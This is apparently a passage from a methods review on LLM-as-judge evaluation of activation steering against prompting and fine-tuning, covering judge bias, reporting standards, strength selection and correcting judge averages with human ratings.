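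There is only suggestive evidence that judges prefer their own text. In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher and Claude-v1 gave its own about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. They considered the data too limited to establish a bias. Those judges were also rating answers they had written themselves, whereas the AxBench judge rates text from another model that has only learned from the judge's text.

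SteerScope partly tests whether a fine-tuned model needs training text written by the judge to score well. It uses DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the training examples and GPT-4o-mini to judge. On Gemma-2-2B-it, LoRA still raised the concept score slightly more than prompting did, so a fine-tuned model can do well without the judge's own text. This result doesn't show how much more LoRA would have gained if GPT-4o-mini had written the examples.

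To test this directly, researchers could train the same method separately on each writer's examples and have both writers judge all the outputs. The scores below are invented.

| Training examples written by | GPT-4o-mini as judge | DeepSeek as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek | 1.20 | 1.05 |

GPT-4o-mini is the more generous judge here, which isn't a bias towards any writer. The useful figure is how much each judge's preference differs from the other's:

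(1.30 − 1.20) − (1.00 − 1.05) = 0.15

This calculation cancels out how generous each judge is and any real difference in quality between the two sets of examples. It doesn't show which judge is biased, so people would also need to rate a sample. Much of the material already exists, since AxBench and SteerScope both have training examples for AxBench's list of 500 concepts.

A judge can also come from the same model family as the model it rates. In Robertson and colleagues' comparison of three judges, Gemma 3 12B gave the highest scores, and it was rating text by Gemma 3 27B. It may give high scores in general, or only to text from its own family. Robertson and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B, so they could test this by having the same judges rate its text. If Gemma's scores were closer to the others there, family preference would be the likelier explanation. That preference would matter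 most for comparisons between steered models, because methods applied to the same model would all benefit, though not necessarily equally.

In *PERSONA*, a language model writes both the rubric and the contrasting prompts from which Feng and colleagues compute the steering vector. The rubric and the vector therefore both depend on how that model describes an outgoing or careless person, even if a different model is the judge. Feng and colleagues address the risk of circular evaluation by comparing the ratings with those of human experts.

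### What a paper needs to report

The name of the judge should include its version and date, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are different models and a company can update a model without changing its name. Anyone who keeps the weights of an open-weight judge, such as Gemma 3 12B, can run the same judge years later. For a commercial model that its maker may withdraw, the best protection is to publish the steered outputs with their ratings, so that other researchers can have a new judge rate the same text.

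A paper should print its judge prompts in full, including any system message and the exact description of every concept. Robertson and colleagues print their coherence prompt and the template for their concept prompt word for word, with two of the 20 concept rubrics as examples, and state that the judge runs at temperature 0. A summary such as "following AxBench" does not show the changes listed in the first table above. The paper should also give the formula for combining the ratings and state whether they were combined before or after averaging.

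The way researchers count failed ratings can also change the scores. A judge may refuse to rate a text, or it may reply in a form that the script can't read. Robertson and colleagues reduced the number of unreadable replies by forcing the judge to use a fixed format. Their concept prompt also lets the judge answer "REFUSAL" when the steered model has clearly declined the question. If the judge did so for 10 answers out of 100 and the other 90 averaged 60, the concept score would be 60 with the refusals dropped and 54 with them counted as zeros. Steering towards a trait such as evil may well produce more refusals at some strengths than at others, so the choice between dropping refusals and counting them as zeros could affect which strength looks best. A paper should report the number of failed ratings for each method and how they were counted.

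Having the new judge rate some outputs from an earlier study also helps. If Castillo and colleagues' judge rated a few hundred of AxBench's original outputs, readers could see how its scores relate to GPT-4o-mini's. The sample would have to include outputs from every kind of method being compared. In *MetaSteer*, some of the three judges scored prompted text higher than others did, but all three scored DiffMean outputs similarly, so a conversion between judges' scores based only on DiffMean outputs would be wrong for prompting.

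## Whether judge errors change which method wins

A judge can misrate much of the text and still rank two methods correctly, as long as it misrates both by similar amounts.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

For each method, the judge's average equals the average that people would have given plus some error. Subtracting one method's average from another's gives

judge's gap = human gap + (error on the first method − error on the second)

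When two methods are compared by their average on one rating, a judge error that shifts both averages equally doesn't change the difference between them. The order changes only if the errors favour the weaker method by more than the gap between the methods in human ratings. With AxBench's combined score, even a constant shift in fluency ratings can change the order of methods whose scores are close.

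In steering studies, judge errors could plausibly differ between methods, because steered, prompted and fine-tuned text fail in different ways. A concept judge would favour steering if it rewarded repetition, and prompting if it overlooked fluent padding. Both errors could affect the same comparison, so it is hard to predict which method would benefit overall.

*A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) measures how much an automatic metric's error varies between machine translation systems. It converts the metric's scores to the human rating scale, calculates the error for each system, and takes the range of those errors. A range of zero would mean that the error is the same for every system. The same calculation would work for steering methods, given human ratings of each one.

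Unequal errors matter most when methods perform similarly. *Verify with Caution* (2025) tested models that check whether a text's sources support its claims, which is a different task from judging steered text. GPT-4 Turbo misordered an average of 26% of system pairs across eight datasets. But human labels showed no statistically clear difference between the systems in most pairs, and the count appears to include cases where the model found a clear difference and people didn't. The 26% figure is weak evidence of how often the model misorders systems that are far apart.

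### People and judges on the same methods

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains some of the most detailed human ratings of steered text. Developers often test chatbots on simulated users, but a language model playing a user tends to write long, formal messages like an assistant. Jeong and colleagues computed a vector that steers Qwen 3.5 9B towards writing like a user. GPT 5 Mini then rated each message from 1 to 5 on brevity, informality and information pacing, which is high when a message doesn't give all its details at once.

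Thirty paid participants rated 200 of the messages on the same scales, with six people rating each message. The table shows the averages over the three qualities.

| Steering strength | People | Judge | Judge minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.23 | 1.63 | −0.60 |
| 0.1 | 2.62 | 1.89 | −0.73 |
| 0.2 | 3.29 | 2.76 | −0.53 |
| 0.3 | 3.77 | 3.39 | −0.38 |

The judge gave lower scores than people did at every strength but ranked the four settings correctly. The gap was smaller at the highest strength, so the total effect of steering was 1.76 points by the judge's scores, compared with 1.54 by people's.

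The judge's errors on individual qualities are larger than the averages show, because they partly cancel. The judge understated the gain in informality (0.48 points, against 1.14 from human raters) and overstated the gain in information pacing (2.42 points, against 1.60). If the study had measured only one of these qualities, the judge's estimate of the effect of steering would have been far off.

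According to the judge, steering at the best layers also beat a prompt that asked for a user-like message. The participants did not rate any prompted messages, so that result depends entirely on the judge.

In two other studies, people ranked the methods in the same order as the judge. In Xu's study of analogies, both put prompted answers first, steered answers second and unsteered answers last. When the human raters chose the answer they preferred, they picked the prompted one 53.7% of the time and the steered one 33.3%. Xenos and colleagues recruited 23 people to rate outputs from four steering methods and the unsteered model. People and the judge each gave Xenos and colleagues' own method, CCS, a combined score of 1.01. The runner-up, Linear-AcT, apparently scored 0.50 with people and 0.66 with the judge.

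The last column below shows how much the judge's gap differs from the human gap, as a share of the rating scale's range.

| Study | Gap | People | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Prompted minus steered | 0.64 | 0.73 | 2% |
| Xenos and colleagues | CCS minus Linear-AcT | 0.51 | 0.35 | 8% |
| Jeong and colleagues | Strongest steering minus none | 1.54 | 1.76 | 6% |
| Xu | Steered minus unsteered | 1.84 | 0.61 | 31% |

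The difference in the last row is large because the judge rated answers without an analogy too generously. The judge was nearly right in the only row that compares prompting with steering. This is encouraging, but that row covers only one kind of target, and people rated only a tenth of the topics the judge rated.

Unlike these studies, *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) had people rate fine-tuned text. It compared prompting, two kinds of fine-tuning and steering vectors for expressing psychological traits and emotions. The study's authors did the rating themselves, comparing pairs of outputs from different methods. Their choices broadly agreed with GPT-4o's, but the margins between methods were smaller.

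Smaller margins could mean that the judge exaggerates the differences, or they could come from noise in the human choices. If careful readers would prefer one method in 80% of pairs, but a rater guesses at random on a third of them, the win rate falls to 70%. This kind of noise narrows a margin without reversing it, so the study is stronger evidence for the judge's ranking of the methods than for the size of the gaps between them.

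Human checks are less useful when the methods are nearly tied. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), ten trained annotators rated answers to 50 prompts without knowing which method had produced them. The new steering method completed the task 85.9% of the time, and the unsteered model 84.0%. The ratings suggest that the method does little harm, but they can't confirm that it helps, because the difference is less than one prompt in 50.

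### Choosing the strength by the judge's scores

Most steering methods have an adjustable strength, and researchers usually choose the value that the judge scores highest. That setting may produce the best text, or text that the judge overrates. Trying more settings creates more chances of choosing an overrated one.

Wu and colleagues select each concept's factor on one half of the instructions and score it on the other, which guards against choosing a factor that did well by chance. But a systematic judge error affects both halves. In the invented example below, the judge gives too much credit for repeated keywords, which become common at a factor of 1.6.

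| Method | People | Judge, first half | Judge, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, factor 1.0 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Steering, factor 1.6 | 0.85 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| Prompting | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

The researcher selects a steering setting of 1.6 on the first half of the instructions, and the second half seems to confirm the choice. Steering appears to beat prompting, 1.31 to 1.25, although people would have preferred prompting to either steering setting. Testing on new instructions doesn't fix this, because the steered text still repeats keywords and the judge still overrates it. Scoring the second half with another judge would help only if that judge didn't also overrate repeated keywords.

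Jeong and colleagues found a real case of this kind. They tried four strengths at each of five layers, and the judge's score rose with every increase in strength. At layer 11, it rose from 1.92 at a strength of 0.1 to 3.65 at 0.4. But above 0.3, the messages were extremely short and largely repeated the task description the model had received. A measure of word overlap with that description rose from 0.30 to 0.71. Choosing by the judge's score alone would have led to the highest strength, but Jeong and colleagues also checked the overlap and stopped at 0.3.

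This may be a fault in the rubric rather than in the judge, though the selected text would be poor in either case. People following the same rubric might also have scored a very short message highly, because it is brief and leaves out details whether or not a real user would write it.

Choosing the steering strength by the judge's scores can inflate steering's results, but not those of prompting or AxBench's fine-tuning baselines, which have no strength to choose. A reported win for steering therefore needs more checking than a reported loss.

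### How large an error it would take

Prompting beat activation steering on AxBench. Averaged over two models and two layers of each, the combined scores were 0.894 for prompting, 0.543 for ReFT-r1 (the best activation-steering method in Wu and colleagues' main comparison) and 0.165 for sparse autoencoders. The scores behind these averages vary considerably.

| Model and layer | Prompting | ReFT-r1 | Sparse autoencoders |
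|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.633 | 0.177 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.509 | 0.151 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.630 | 0.191 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.401 | 0.140 |

Prompting's average lead over sparse autoencoders is 0.73 points, or 36% of the scale. This is larger than any difference between the human and judge gaps in the earlier table, including the one for unsteered text. Prompting also scored higher than sparse autoencoders on 94.5% of concepts, counting ties as half, so a few badly misjudged concepts can't account for the lead.

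The average lead over ReFT-r1 is 0.35 points, or 18% of the scale. A judge error of that size is possible but would be larger than those found between pairs of active methods. On layer 10 of the smaller model, the lead is only 0.065 points. An error well within the observed range could reverse it, so the two methods are best treated as tied there.

Yang and colleagues find that recent steering methods such as A-PSR do better than prompting on AxBench's combined score. However, the judge's scores also determined each method's steering strength, and this selection could have inflated the advantage. After adding more measures of damage, they conclude that steering still falls short of prompting.

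They averaged eleven side effects and plotted the average against the concept score for every steering strength. Seven of the eleven, including tests of knowledge, mathematics and social bias, need no language-model judge. No steering method, at any strength, had both a higher concept score and less average damage than prompting. Since the comparison covers all the strengths tested, it doesn't depend on which strength the judge would have selected.

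The result could still depend on giving all eleven side effects equal weight. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights, with every possible set equally likely, and repeated the comparison with each. In 99.8% of the draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model, no steering setting beat prompting on both measures. When they used weights that put most of the weight on a few side effects, the figures fell to 89% and 92%.

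The concept score in this comparison still comes from GPT-4o-mini. If that judge often missed the concept in lightly steered text, light steering might match prompting on concept presence while doing less damage. Human ratings of lightly steered text would test this. Errors in the fluency and relevance scores matter less because each score makes up only one eleventh of the damage measure.

### The case for sparse autoencoders

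In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen challenged the AxBench result. With better features and labels, sparse autoencoders came close to the published LoRA scores and narrowed the gap to prompting, but prompting still scored higher. These findings are more modest than the paper's title, which states that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines".

The judge may have been GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, but much else changed too.

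| Part of the procedure | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Neuronpedia descriptions | Stack Exchange tags |
| Choice of features | Sampled from Neuronpedia | Best matches between features and tags |
| Intervention | Adds the feature's direction | Holds the feature at a fixed value |
| Strengths tried | 14 | 20 |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |

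The best control for a change of judge is the rerun of the sparse-autoencoder baseline, which used 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia labels and largely reproduced the AxBench scores. If the improvement had come from a more generous judge, the way of applying the feature, or the range of strengths, these scores should have risen as well.

In a second control, Jørgensen and Hansen kept the Neuronpedia labels for both the features their procedure selected and random features. The selected features still steered better, so at least part of the improvement comes from better features rather than from labels that are easier for the judge to recognise.

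The controls don't rule out that a new judge might score the old labels as before but give higher scores than the old judge for short tags such as "baseball". Rating one set of outputs for the new tags with both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini would settle this.

The comparison with LoRA would be unfair even with a perfect judge. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's scores from Wu and colleagues, who had trained it on the Neuronpedia concepts, and compared them with sparse-autoencoder scores for the simpler tags. Prompting improved considerably with the simpler tags, so LoRA probably would have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also used the judge's concept scores to tune their selection procedure on layer 32 and seven of the eleven forums. They didn't use layer 17 or the other four forums for tuning, but the same judge scored the results for those too.

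The published examples include judge scores that are too low and others that are too high. When the target concept was cavalry, the steered model began its interpretation of "The chicken is ready to eat" with a hungry horse, and the judge gave the concept a 0. Another instruction asked for names for a video channel about applying to graduate school. The steered model suggested "Dino Academy" and "Jurassic Jigs" for a "dinosaur-themed YouTube channel", and the judge gave it full marks for relevance.

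Jørgensen and Hansen show four cases in which they think the judge missed the concept. In three of them the fluency or relevance score was also 0, so correcting the concept score would leave the combined score at 0. Only the cavalry answer would get a higher combined score. Four examples are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show why an error in one rating may have little effect on a method's final score.

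### Correcting the judge with human ratings

A researcher doesn't have to know why a judge is wrong to correct its averages. People rate a random sample of each method's outputs, and the researcher calculates how far their scores differ from the judge's on that sample:

corrected average = judge's average + average of (human score − judge score)

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The judge's ratings of many outputs give a rough average, and the human labels measure its error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves, for yes-or-no ratings, that the corrected average is unbiased for any number of labels. With few labels it may be far from the truth, but its errors average out to zero. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that judging more outputs reduces the random error without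 adding new bias.

Each method needs its own correction, because applying the same correction to every method would leave the gaps between their scores unchanged. In this invented example, the judge rated 1,000 outputs per method, and people and the judge both rated a separate sample of 100.

| | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Average human-minus-judge difference | −0.20 | −0.05 |
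| Corrected average | 1.10 | 1.20 |

The correction puts prompting ahead, but the new order is uncertain. Suppose the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 and the differences between human and judge scores have one of 0.5. The standard error of each corrected average is then

√(0.7² / 1,000 + 0.5² / 100) ≈ 0.055

The standard error of the gap between two such averages is √2 times as large, or about 0.077. The 95% confidence interval for prompting's lead of 0.10 runs from about −0.05 to 0.25, so steering could still be ahead. Having the judge rate 10,000 outputs per method would lower the standard error only to 0.071, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

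With about 310 labels per method, the interval would just exclude zero if the estimated lead stayed at 0.10. At three ratings per output and half a minute per rating, one person would need about 15 hours to label both methods. But if the true lead is 0.10, the estimate will fall below that about half the time, and 310 labels per method will then be too few. To have an 80% chance of determining which method is better, a researcher would need about 460 labels per method and 5,000 judged outputs.

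The judge saves only a modest amount of human work here. If human scores also have a standard deviation of 0.7, people would need to rate about 380 outputs per method to settle the same gap without a judge, compared with 310 with one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that gives the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well they predict human scores. In this example the best weight is about 0.6, which reduces the number of labels needed to about 200. The correction can perform poorly with very few labels, so the paper's software requires at least 15.

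For AxBench's combined score, people need to rate all three qualities of each output. The researcher then calculates one combined score for each output from the human ratings and another from the judge's, and takes the difference. Here too, the researcher has to combine the ratings before averaging across outputs.

### Drawing the sample

The labelled sample has to include every method in the comparison, preferably with the same concepts and instructions for each, because human ratings of one method's outputs can't correct the judge's errors on another's. The people in Xenos and colleagues' study rated no prompted text, so their ratings can't show whether the judge is biased for or against prompting. Labelling a few outputs for each of many concepts is also better than labelling many outputs for a few concepts, because errors on the same concept tend to be correlated and the formula above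 assumes they are not.

For methods with an adjustable strength, the sample should cover several strengths, including weak ones and some above the one the judge rates highest. The judge's error can change with strength, as it did for Jeong and colleagues, and researchers can't tell from labels at one strength whether they chose the right one. If the human ratings lead them to choose a different strength, they should compute the final score from a new set of labels, because the new choice may have done well in the first set by chance.

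Degenerate text should stay in the sample in its natural proportion. Removing text such as the carrot loops before people see it would hide the errors most specific to steering. If such text is rare, a researcher can include more of it and reweight the sample afterwards. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) took one output for every concept, then added more so that each of the judge's categories was well represented.

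A sample like that needs weighting before it can correct an average. Suppose the judge gives 20% of a method's outputs a combined score of 0, but these outputs make up half of the labelled sample. People score them 0.30 points higher than the judge on average and score the rest 0.10 points lower. The unweighted average difference is +0.10, which has the wrong sign. Weighting each group by its share of the method's outputs gives the correct figure, 0.2 × 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.10 = −0.02.

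Raters shouldn't know which method produced a text, how strong the steering was or how the judge scored it. The simplest way to arrange this is to shuffle the outputs of all methods together. Blinding won't be perfect, because anyone who has read about steering will guess where a text that keeps repeating "carrot" came from. Raters from outside the study are less likely to make that guess or to care which method wins.
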